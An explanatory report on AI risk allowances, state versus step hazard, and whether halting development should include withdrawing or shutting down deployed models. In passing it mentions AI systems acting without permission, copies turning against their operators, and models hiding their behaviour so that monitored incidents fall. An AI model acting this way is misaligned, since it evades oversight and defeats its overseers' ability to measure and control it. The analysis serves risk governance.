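# Whether exhausting an AI risk allowance should require withdrawing already-deployed models

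## Risk allowances and rules for halting AI development

A risk allowance for artificial intelligence, which some writers call a risk budget, is a fixed total of catastrophic risk that AI activity may impose over a stated period. Every month in which companies build and run powerful AI systems uses up part of it. A halting rule specifies in advance what must stop when the allowance runs out. Most proposals for a halt focus on training, which produces new and more capable systems. Deployed systems are a separate matter because they keep running after training stops and may keep adding risk.

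### Models, weights and release

An AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. Modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Training sets the weights over weeks or months. Thousands of specialised chips repeatedly run the model on huge quantities of data, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly to reduce them. Engineers do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, and they cannot reliably tell from the weights how a model will act in a situation unlike its training.

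Inference is the use of a finished model. Chips combine a user's question or task with the model's weights to produce an answer, without changing the weights. A company could therefore stop all training and continue to serve its customers as usual.

The weights of a closed model stay on servers that the developer or its contracted partners control, and customers reach the model over the internet, so the developer can cut off their access at any time. If the developer instead releases a model with open weights, anyone can download and copy the weights and run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot shut down those copies.

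Companies also use their models internally, often before releasing them to the public. This is called internal deployment. Staff use the models to write code and run experiments, including experiments that help develop the next model. A model that only its developer's employees can use is still deployed, and it can still do harm. The most capable models at any given time, released or not, are called frontier models.

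### How an allowance runs out

The arithmetic is the same as for machine failures or human mortality. The hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe at some point in the period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

At a hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year, H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.113, or about 11 percent. (The answer falls a little short of 12 percent because the later months matter only if the world has got through the earlier ones.)

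The formula can also be used to work out how long an allowance will last. An allowance of 10 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. At a hazard of 1 percent a month, it runs out during the eleventh month. At a tenth of that rate, it lasts almost nine years. The allowance is exhausted when the estimated risk already incurred equals it, even if nothing has gone wrong, just as someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has still run a one-in-six risk.

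Hazard rates from separate sources add. If three companies each contribute 1 percent a month, the combined rate is 3 percent, and they use up the 10 percent allowance in three and a half months. A careful company's rivals can therefore use up most of the common allowance.

People use the word "budget" for both a cumulative risk allowance and a cap on the monthly rate, but only the cumulative allowance can run out and so need a rule for what happens when it does. A company that holds its hazard rate at 1 percent a month can obey a 1 percent cap forever, because the cap applies to each month separately. Its total risk meanwhile climbs to 11 percent after one year, 45 percent after five and 70 percent after ten.

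In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) use "risk budget" for a cap of this kind. They define risk as the expected harm from a deployed system and set a separate maximum for the risk from each of its data, its hardware and its models. The system complies as long as its current risk stays within the sum of those maximums. If the operator repairs a fault and the risk falls, the system regains room under the cap. Under a cumulative allowance, the repair would slow the use of the remaining allowance, but the risk that people have already run would still count against it.

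### Where the idea stands

The closest thing to an allowance in the literature on AI risk management is the risk tolerance described in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper from SaferAI. A risk tolerance is a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed, which the paper compares to a budget that the developer may "spend" on different capabilities. For instance, a company that cares most about coding might assign a larger share of that budget to the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

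To make the tolerance usable, they turn it into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for what the model can do, such as its score on a test of hacking skill, and one for how good the safeguards must be once a model reaches that score. If the safeguards fall short, development pauses until they improve. After release, the developer keeps measuring and may need to add safeguards if serious incidents occur.

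Campos and colleagues prefer to state a risk tolerance per unit of time, so the allowance renews each period. One of their examples allows up to a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A developer could use the whole tolerance every year for five years without breaching it, but the chance of at least one such event in that time would reach 41 percent.

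*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a numerical cap on risk. Governments would appoint several outside risk assessors and give them employee-level access to each frontier company. The assessors would estimate the risk from the company's operations over a coming period, and a weighted average of their estimates would count as the company's risk. The example rule requires each company to incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month, where existential risk means an irreversible takeover by AI.

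The group derives that figure from a total risk. It supposes, for illustration, that at full speed AI would take 1.5 years to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 percent chance of takeover along the way. It then supposes that regulation could cut that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies, this comes to roughly 1 percent each per month, since three companies at 1 percent for eighteen months give H = 0.54 and a probability of 42 percent.

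There is therefore a cumulative figure behind the monthly one, but the example rule would enforce only the monthly one. If regulation stretched those eighteen months to three years, as pacing is meant to do, every company could stay exactly at its cap throughout and the total would come to 66 percent. A regulator could lower the cap to compensate, but it would have to keep a running total to know how far to lower it, and would then be operating something very like a cumulative allowance.

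AI takeover is also hard to define. The AI Futures Project notes that a late marker, such as a billion deaths, may come after governments have lost the power to intervene. An early marker, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's own data centre, is more useful but vaguer and harder to agree on. A risk allowance would have the same problem, because a total risk means little until everybody agrees on the event it refers to.

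The group has since become less supportive of this type of regulation, at least for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the group's blog, Westover (2026) argues against making a company's progress depend on whether outside auditors accept its argument that a model is safe. Westover writes that there is no mature science of risk assessment, so the judgments would be unprincipled, and commercial pressure would bias them towards approval. Westover would rather start with blunter limits that need no risk estimate, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research.

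That objection also applies to a cumulative allowance, which depends on accurate risk estimates. If assessors estimate the hazard rate at 0.5 percent a month when it is 1.5 percent, a 10 percent allowance that seems likely to last 21 months will run out in seven. Nobody would notice, because a month of high risk usually looks the same as a month of low risk while it is happening.

No law or developer appears to have set a cumulative risk allowance. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues found that no developer explicitly set even a risk tolerance of the kind they describe. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project pointed out that an assessment of the frontier companies by METR, an outside evaluator, contained no quantitative risk estimates, which would be needed to calculate a cumulative total.

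### What halting proposals do about models already in use

Some proposals to halt or slow AI development rest on other grounds, and their wording shows which activities they would stop. The risk cap is the last of four options in the AI Futures Project post. The other three are a temporary pause on improving frontier models, a minimum share of computing power for customers and for safety research, and a limit on which models may assist in AI research.

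Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an international agreement to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, and controls on computing hardware would let inspectors verify compliance.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects a pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) instead outlines legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits. The central provisions, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), would let government block commercial releases, and also internal training and deployment, when they present an unacceptable risk to the public. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60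 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

The last proposal comes from a lawsuit. On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press).

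| Proposal | What it would stop or limit | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, pause | All improvement of frontier models | Keep running, possibly on all of a company's computing power |
| AI Futures Project, computing minimums | Most computing for capability research | Keep running; about 70% of computing goes to outside customers |
| AI Futures Project, age limit | AI research with models less than about nine months old | Silent on uses other than AI research |
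| AI Futures Project, risk cap | Operations above, for example, 1% existential risk a month | Favours un-deploying a misaligned model; no general duty to withdraw |
| International agreement, Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 operations | Expressly allows "continued use of current AI technology" |
| Amodei's November plan, as quoted by Lifland | Releases, training and internal deployment with unacceptable risk | Power to block; the quoted provision is silent on reversing a past release |
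| Nonprofits' lawsuit, as reported by Swenson | Developing or deploying new models | The reported request concerns new models |

Under some of these plans, existing models would do more work. If a company may not train models, selling inference is the obvious way to earn money from its idle chips. In an example from Larsen and Dean's (2026) *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a later AI Futures proposal, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing and service to customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. If risk grows with use, such a slowdown would raise the risk from deployed models while lowering the risk from new ones.

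The international agreement is the strictest of the proposals on training, but it too allows existing models to stay in use. None of the fifteen articles described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) requires withdrawing a model. A facility must shut down if inspectors cannot verify what its chips are doing, which could interrupt a service, but that rule regulates chips rather than models. The same summary cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10^25 operations in training, ten times the proposed limit. People could keep using those models even though nobody could lawfully train another at that scale. This is coherent if nearly all the danger comes from moving to more capable models (step risk) and very little from continuing to run the present ones (state risk). Scher and colleagues do describe the applications they want to preserve as "current, safe" ones.

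Two of the sources go further than their rows in the table suggest. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, wrote that the release of frontier models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". Reversal would cover a model already on the market, though the trigger is a fault in that model. The nonprofits' legal argument is also broader than the order they reportedly seek. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint calls five practices unlawful. Three of them concern deployment, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that current frontier systems are already breaking the law and causing harm. If a court accepted that, it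 would be odd to limit the remedy to future systems.

None of these proposals contains a cumulative allowance, so none needed a rule on whether exhausting one should oblige developers to withdraw deployed models as well as stop training new ones. A company that exceeds a monthly cap can do better the next month, but once a cumulative allowance is exhausted, any hazard rate above zero takes the total past the limit. Suppose a government sets an allowance of 10 percent, and every developer stops training on the day assessors conclude that it has run out. The deployed models stay in use, and unless their hazard rate is zero, the total passes 10 percent almost at once and keeps rising. Withdrawing them would reduce that further risk where withdrawal is possible, but it would also take away tools that a great many people rely on, including models that may have contributed almost nothing to the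 total.

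## The risk that continues after development stops

Step risk ends when development stops, but state risk continues for as long as powerful models stay in use. The more of the risk is state risk, the further the total will exceed the allowance after a halt.

### State risk and step risk

The distinction between state risk and step risk comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes with being in a particular state, and a step risk as one that comes with moving to a new state. State risk grows with time. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes.

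Writers who use the distinction usually classify AI as a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that the arrival of superintelligence would be a single event, after which the total risk would probably stop rising, because either the catastrophe would have happened or the superintelligence could prevent later ones. The state risks, on this view, are background dangers such as asteroids. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to a dangerous operation considered by a patient with severe heart disease, where the disease stands for everything that may kill people while they wait.

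If a rule halts AI development, the risk from models already in use becomes part of the background risk that people live with.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model this risk for technology in general. In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ(A) depends only on the level of technology, A, and is always above zero. The probability of surviving indefinitely is e raised to minus the area under the hazard curve, so long-term survival is possible only if that area is finite. Freezing technology at its present level holds the hazard rate at a constant positive value, so the area grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Further development at least offers a chance of reaching a level where the hazard falls towards zero. In the abstract of the revised version, released in December 2025, they also criticize earlier work for treating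 stagnation as perfectly safe, which is wrong if any risky technology already exists.

They treat step risk, which they call transition risk, separately. Stagnation does reduce this risk, because dangerous experiments that nobody runs cannot go wrong. Running the same experiments sooner does not change their total risk, unless running many at once is disproportionately dangerous. In that case, according to a passage of the revised paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises transition risk, but the safest growth rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

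This is mainly an argument against stagnation, and it assumes that a stagnating society keeps the technology it has. The same model also covers a society that temporarily gives some of it up. Moving from level A to a safer level Ã changes cumulative risk by δ(Ã) − δ(A) per unit of time spent at Ã. Withdrawing a model is a small, selective version of this move. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results cover only changes that speed up or slow down all technology together, but the two accept that selective policies, such as supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens, may do better.

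### A hazard formula for AI companies

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to frontier AI. An AI company divides a growing supply of computing power among its customers, capability research and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

F is the capability of the company's best model. It runs from 0, for a model that fully automates coding, to 1, for a model that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

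The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the monthly danger of operating a model of that capability. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), explains that a model in use has repeated opportunities to be misused or to act against its developers' intentions.

The second term is the step hazard, where Ḟ is the pace of progress in units of capability per month and k(F) is the danger per unit gained. Training a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties.

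S is the stock of safety knowledge, meaning what researchers have learned about aligning, inspecting and testing models. Increasing S reduces both hazards by the same proportion. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the hazard rate.

A pause sets Ḟ to zero. The second term disappears, and h(F) · e^(−S) remains for as long as the model stays in use.

A slowdown removes less risk than a stop. Suppose a company needs a year to cross some stretch of capability, with a state hazard of 0.002 a month and a total hazard of 0.03 from the steps. If we ignore any gain in safety knowledge, the cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.002 + 0.03 = 0.054. If the company takes two years instead, the steps still add 0.03, but the state hazard accumulates for twice as long and the total rises to 0.078.

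Gan finds the same effect on a larger scale. One rule he studies cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power and gives 25 percent to safety research, so going from F = 0 to F = 1 takes 30 months instead of 18. This slowdown raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. The same kind of rule lowers it by almost 59 points if safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, but only because researchers use the extra time to build up S.

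### When stopping is not enough

Now suppose that a regulator imposes a ceiling, c, on the monthly hazard rate. Rearranging the formula gives the fastest pace that complies:

Ḟ = [c · e^S − h(F)] / k(F)

If the state hazard after protection, h(F) · e^(−S), is below the ceiling, some development can continue. If it equals the ceiling, development must stop. If it is above the ceiling, the formula gives a negative pace. Even stopping development would not comply, because the model the company is already running exceeds the ceiling by itself.

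The company can then wait for S to rise, or it can lower F. F never falls in Gan's model, but a real company with a closed model could lower it by withdrawing its best system and going back to an older one. Unlike safety research, withdrawal reduces the hazard immediately.

In Gan's scenario, the hazard ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together. The final model's state hazard, before any safety knowledge, is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. (A hazard rate is not a probability, so it can exceed 1. At 2.82 a month, the average wait for a catastrophe would be about eleven days.) Safety research would have to halve that hazard almost six times to reach the ceiling. With every chip assigned to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.

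A company working at full speed would learn enough about safety along the way to bring the final state hazard down to about 0.60 a month. If it halted just short of the last milestone, it would remove an equal amount of step hazard, but the remaining hazard would still be twelve times the ceiling. On Gan's figures, even if the company then switched every chip to safety research, the hazard would take more than ten months to fall below the ceiling. By then the cumulative hazard since the halt would be about 2.3, which corresponds to a 90 percent probability of catastrophe.

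An early halt, by contrast, adds little risk. At the start of the scenario, the state hazard is only 0.00235 a month. A 12-month pause at that point would add 0.028 of cumulative hazard if nothing improved, but it adds only 0.018 because safety research reduces the hazard by 8.3 percent each month. If the pause never ended and safety research continued at the same rate, the state hazard would total about 0.027 over all future time, compared with a cumulative hazard of 1.386 for development at full speed.

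The state hazard therefore grows about 250-fold from one end of the scenario to the other. On these numbers, whether a halt in development also needs to include withdrawing deployed models depends mostly on how capable the models are when the halt begins.

The numbers are guesses. Gan takes the 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the 18 months and several other inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and states that the results are not estimates. The even split between state and step hazard, which matters most here, is an assumption. If state hazard were a tenth of the total instead, the final model's unprotected figure would be roughly 0.56 a month, about 11 times the ceiling. With no state hazard, halting development would remove all the risk, and there would be no reason to withdraw any models.

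The factor of 57 also depends partly on how Gan chose the ceiling, which is set so that obeying it uses up exactly one year of delay. When Gan reruns the scenario with a 5 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75, the matching ceiling falls to 0.0018 a month and the factor doesn't change. The algebra shows that, for any choice of numbers, a halt alone cannot meet the ceiling if the state hazard is above it.

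The main scenario also stops counting danger once F reaches 1, on the assumption that an AI at that level, if still under control, could help align its successors. This assumption fits a halting rule poorly, because a company that halts partway never reaches that level, so its state hazard has no such end date.

### A worked example

Gan's ceiling applies to each month's risk, so it limits the total only loosely. Risk held at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for the full 30 months that the scenario allows would produce a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, although the probabilities under the simulated policies are far lower. Gan notes that a cumulative budget would bound the probability directly.

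Once a risk budget is exhausted, no amount of safety research can keep a running model within it. This is because the safety knowledge needed to bring a model under a ceiling c is ln(h/c), which grows without limit as c approaches zero. The practical question is how fast the overshoot grows, which a small example with made-up figures can show.

Suppose the allowance is a cumulative hazard of 0.02, or a probability of about 2 percent, and all of it has been used. Developers are working on new models. Four models are already deployed, of which A, B and C are closed and D has open weights.

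| Source of risk | Hazard per month | Hazard per year | Yearly hazard as a share of the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development of new models | 0.0005 | 0.0060 | 30% |
| Closed model A | 0.0004 | 0.0048 | 24% |
| Closed model B | 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 6% |
| Closed model C | 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 6% |
| Open-weight model D | 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 6% |
| **Total before the halt** | **0.0012** | **0.0144** | **72%** |
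| **Left after the halt** | **0.0007** | **0.0084** | **42%** |

A halt removes the risk in the first row. The remaining 0.0007 a month adds up to 0.0084 in the first year, which raises the total probability from about 2 percent to 2.8 percent, 42 percent over the allowance. After 29 months, the four models will have used up a second allowance as large as the first. Without the halt, that would have taken 17 months, so the halt is worthwhile, but it only slows the overshoot. Model A accounts for four sevenths of the remaining risk.

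The example assumes that the halt removes all the development hazard on the first day, which may overstate the halt's benefit. If a company stops training but its staff keep using an unreleased model internally, that model still carries state hazard, and the halt reduces risk by less than 0.0005 a month.

### When the freed computing power goes to customers

The example also assumes that people use the four models as much after the halt as before. They would use them much more under a pause that gives customers all computing power, such as the simplest one suggested by the AI Futures Project. In Gan's reference case, capability research takes 50 percent of computing power, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. Giving customers everything would immediately multiply their share by 2.2. Gan also assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, so a year into the pause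 customers would have almost nine times as much as before it began. Each chip would also do more work, because engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, which the AI Futures Project lists as a weakness of this kind of pause.

In Gan's formula, none of this affects the state hazard, h, which depends on capability and not on how many copies are running. He finds that a 12-month all-customer pause, started at its best date, lowers the probability of catastrophe by 12 percentage points, while a 12-month pause that moves research computing into safety work, also started at its best date, lowers it by 55. The difference comes from how much the company learns about safety, and would be the same however many copies customers ran.

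This is hard to reconcile with Gan's own explanation of state hazard. If a deployed model is dangerous because it has repeated opportunities to cause harm, more copies doing more tasks should mean more opportunities.

A simple way to include volume is to multiply the state hazard by v^β, where v is the amount of use divided by the amount on the day of the halt. Volume has no effect if β = 0, as in Gan's model, while doubling use doubles the hazard if β = 1. The table uses this formula for closed models A, B and C, with v = 100/45 (about 2.2). Model D stays at 0.0001 because it runs on other people's machines.

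| How state hazard responds to use | Hazard per month after the halt | Overshoot in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (β = 0) | 0.0007 | 42% |
| With the square root of use (β = 0.5) | 0.0010 | 60% |
| In proportion to use (β = 1) | 0.0014 | 86% |

In the last row, the halt raises the hazard from 0.0012 to 0.0014 a month. With β = 1, an 83 percent increase in the use of the closed models cancels the entire benefit of stopping development, and any larger increase leaves the hazard higher than it was before the halt.

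Nobody knows the right value of β, and it probably differs between dangers. The risk that someone uses a model to help build a weapon depends mostly on whether that person can get access and defeat the safeguards, and a company that doubles its capacity for office work hardly changes either. Accidents in which a model damages something it manages seem more likely to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Loss of control is harder to predict. Copies of one model share the same weights, so a thousand copies are not a thousand independent chances that one of them turns against its operators. But if they did turn, a thousand copies could do more than one and would be harder to shut down.

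Economics offers some precedent for a hazard that grows with volume, though the volume is the size of the economy, not the use of an AI model. An earlier draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Aschenbrenner alone, uses "scale effect" for the way existential risk changes with scale, and describes a scale effect of exactly zero as a knife-edge assumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a case in which the extinction hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the hazard. If AI use affected the hazard in the same way, the first few doublings of use after a halt in development would add meaningfully to the hazard, but by much less than in proportion to use.

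A halting rule doesn't require measuring β first. It could hold the use of each model at its level on the day the allowance ran out, or send the freed computing power to safety research. The first would cost companies revenue. The second would be hard to verify because, according to the AI Futures Project, outsiders find it difficult to tell safety research from capability research.

### Whether the remaining risk can fall

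So far the deployed models' hazard has stayed level or gone up. A defender of the simple halt can reply that it should go down because developers improve their safeguards, monitors get better at catching misuse, and others patch their software and prepare for epidemics. On this view, 0.0007 a month is the initial hazard, and withdrawing the models would remove a risk that is already declining.

The reply works if the hazard falls fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an example in which safety policies divide the hazard by (1 + t)², where t is time. If t is in years and the hazard starts at 0.0084 a year, the total over all future time is 0.0084, so the overshoot never exceeds 42 percent of the allowance. If the hazard is instead divided by (1 + t), it still falls every year, but the total grows without limit and uses up a second allowance in just under ten years.

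At Gan's fitted rate of decline, 8.3 percent a month, about 36 percent of the starting hazard remains after a year, compared with 25 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second. Applying this rate to closed models A, B and C, with D unchanged, cuts the first year's overshoot from 42 to 28 percent. The closed models would then add about 0.007 in total, however long they stayed in use.

That rate assumes ordinary spending on safety research, which some halts would prevent. In the all-customer pause, no computing power goes to improving models, and Gan assumes that learning continues at half speed because the company still studies its deployed systems. The overshoot in the example would then be 34 percent. A rule that bans all training could also stop a developer from retraining model A to fix a known fault, although the developer could still add filters and monitoring around the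 model.

The hazard from an unchanged model can also rise as users find new ways around its safeguards, programmers build better tools on top of it, and companies connect it to more of their systems. Gan's h(F) is fixed for a given capability, so it doesn't account for this increase.

It is hard to show that the hazard has fallen, because a catastrophe has never happened and its absence so far is very weak evidence. To conclude from that absence alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the hazard is below 0.0007 a month, assessors would need about 4,280 months, or 357 years, without a catastrophe.

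Assessors would have to rely on events that happen more often. They could have testers with the same skill, time and budget repeatedly attack the same deployed model, using newly discovered methods if they wish. If breaking the safeguards took the testers a day in January and three weeks in December, that would be evidence of progress. A fixed list of old attacks would show much less, since a developer can train against the list. Assessors could also count near misses, such as dangerous requests that got through or actions that a model took without permission. The total matters as well as the rate. If use doubles while the number of near misses per task falls by a third, the total still rises by a third. Search effort must also stay the same, because a company can report fewer incidents by searching less. For defences outside the company, assessors could measure how long operators of critical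 software take to install a patch, or how often firms that make DNA to order catch a test order for something dangerous.

Such measurements are much better at showing whether the hazard has risen or fallen than by how much. Converting them into a hazard rate requires the probability that a near miss becomes a catastrophe, which nobody knows. Recorded incidents would also fall if a model had become better at hiding its behaviour. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. Amodei argues that today's models have made such research far more productive than it was a few years ago, which Gan counts as a reason for optimism but not a number that a regulator can rely on. An assessor might therefore have good evidence that model A is safer than it was a year ago and still be unable to say whether its hazard rate has fallen from 0.0004 a month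 to 0.0003 or to 0.0001.

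## What it means to withdraw a model

Withdrawal avoids much of this measurement problem, because a model that nobody can run adds nothing to the hazard rate, whatever its safeguards. But people use "withdrawal" to mean refusing new customers, cutting off existing ones, stopping the company's own staff from using the model, or destroying the weights, and each of these leaves a different amount of risk.

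### Withdrawal, recall and deletion

Broadly, withdrawing a model means ending access to it, but the European Union's AI Act uses the word more narrowly. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from "being made available on the market". Recall applies to systems that deployers already have, and aims to return them to the provider, take them out of service or disable them. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the Act's 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged.

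The distinction between withdrawal and recall suits physical goods. A manufacturer withdraws the toasters still in shops and recalls the ones in people's kitchens. The two measures are harder to tell apart for a closed AI model, which customers reach only through accounts. Turning away new customers is a withdrawal in the EU sense. Cutting off a hospital that already uses the model looks like a recall, since it disables a system that a deployer has, although nothing is returned. A lawyer could argue that a company supplies its model afresh with every request, in which case withdrawal would cover existing customers too. The definitions leave this open. If legislators wrote a halting rule that used the Act's "withdrawal" but omitted "recall", every existing business customer might stay connected.

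Both definitions also refer to AI systems. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model separately, as something companies can build into many systems. If a software company recalls a faulty loan-assessment tool, the model inside it keeps running in every other product that uses it.

Suspension is a withdrawal that lasts for a set time or until the developer meets some condition, and the developer can end it in an afternoon. Disabling makes a copy unusable where it is, for example by cancelling a software key. Deletion destroys the weights. It is close to permanent, because the developer would have to pay for the training again and would get a somewhat different model. Deletion also prevents theft, as long as the developer finds every backup and every copy held by a partner.

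None of these measures undoes what a model has already done. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that biased decisions and dependent workflows can outlast the system that produced them, and proposes a decommissioning protocol for dealing with them. The paper is about uses such as recruitment and credit. For catastrophic risk, the equivalents would be a weapon design that someone has already downloaded or malicious code already in a power company's network.

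### Where models run and who can switch them off

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|
| The developer's app and programming interface | The developer |
| Cloud companies that resell access | The cloud company, and the developer if the contract allows |
| A customer's own servers | The customer |
| Phones, laptops and other devices | The owner, and the manufacturer if its updates get through |
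| Inside the developer | The developer |
| Fine-tuned versions | Whoever holds the new weights |
| Other models trained on its outputs | Whoever holds those models' weights |
| Stolen copies | The thief, or a cloud company that discovers it is hosting one |
| Published weights | Each person who runs a copy |

A developer has the most control over a model that it serves itself. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company disabled both models for all customers the same day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A developer that cannot identify the affected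 users may have to withdraw a model from everyone.

Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also sell access to Anthropic's models. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, when the government lifted the order, Anthropic restored access on its own platforms on 1 July, and the cloud companies' customers regained access soon after. A halting rule would have to apply to these companies too. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that developers require any partner with access to a model's weights to comply with the developer's decisions to restrict or remove the model.

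A customer that runs the model on its own servers can keep it running against the developer's wishes. In April 2026, Anthropic told a US appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic had a reason to stress this because it was fighting the government's attempt to label it a supply chain risk, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. If the statement is accurate, only the Pentagon can end that deployment, so a rule that binds developers alone would not cover it.

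The problem is worse when a government doesn't want to cooperate. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 tools for governing models in use, including procedures for cutting off customers and shutting models down. Fifteen rely on technology that major companies already use commercially. But against a state that hosts the model itself, Ansari rated 17 tools inadequate and the other three only partly adequate, mainly because they depend on a cooperative operator.

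Small models can run on a phone or laptop without an internet connection. The manufacturer may be able to remove such a model through a software update, but the owner can stay offline or refuse the update.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on examples of a particular task. When a customer does this through the developer's own service, the new weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can switch that version off too. To do so, it needs a record of which versions were derived from which model. Regulators who list models by name can easily overlook a derived version. Constantin (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers kept their access to Mythos Preview during the June suspension, including the industrial security firm Dragos and the network equipment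 maker Cisco. Mythos Preview was an earlier release that Anthropic had limited to roughly 200 organisations.

Withdrawing a model doesn't affect other models trained on its outputs. Those models have their own weights and may have acquired much of the withdrawn model's ability.

A developer loses all control of a model once it is stolen. But running a large model takes a lot of hardware, which the thief might have to rent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could help detect harmful deployments and enforce a shutdown. This could also work for some published weights, but many people can run those on their own machines.

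A developer's own staff can still use a model after public access ends. Customers reach the model through an app or a programming interface, and closing these does not affect the weights or the chips that run them. The June order applied to some internal use because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but not its American ones.

The AI Act's definition of withdrawal has a similar gap, because a model that only staff use isn't on the market. The Act's term "putting into service" covers a system that a company supplies for its own use. But its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and much internal deployment fits that description.

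If half of a model's hazard comes from the developer's use of it in research, ending public access removes at most the other half, and less if the company gives the freed chips to its researchers. To eliminate the hazard, a halting rule would have to bar everyone from running the model, perhaps with an exception for safety tests under tight security.

### Measures short of shutdown

Withdrawal is the most drastic of the measures that O'Brien and colleagues call deployment corrections, which developers can take when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. They sort these measures into five groups.

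A developer can limit who uses a model by blocking particular people or cutting off everyone except an approved list. It can also limit volume, for example by capping the number of requests per hour or the number of applications that run on the model. Limits on capability include filtering out dangerous answers, shortening the amount of text the model can consider at once, and preventing it from setting its own sub-goals. Limits on use rule out high-stakes applications, or stop the model from browsing the web and operating other software. Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting the power, deleting the model, or barring its return until an independent review approves it.

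These measures address different parts of the hazard. A volume limit helps only with dangers that grow with use. It would do little to stop one determined person from asking a hundred well-chosen questions about a pathogen. Filters and identity checks matter more in that case.

In one of the paper's invented cases, a company raises its hourly request limit, which makes it practical for customers to build autonomous agents on its model. Some use these agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers in areas such as emergency services and energy, so nobody loses access to the model entirely. It raises the limit again several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other restrictions.

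### Preparing for a shutdown

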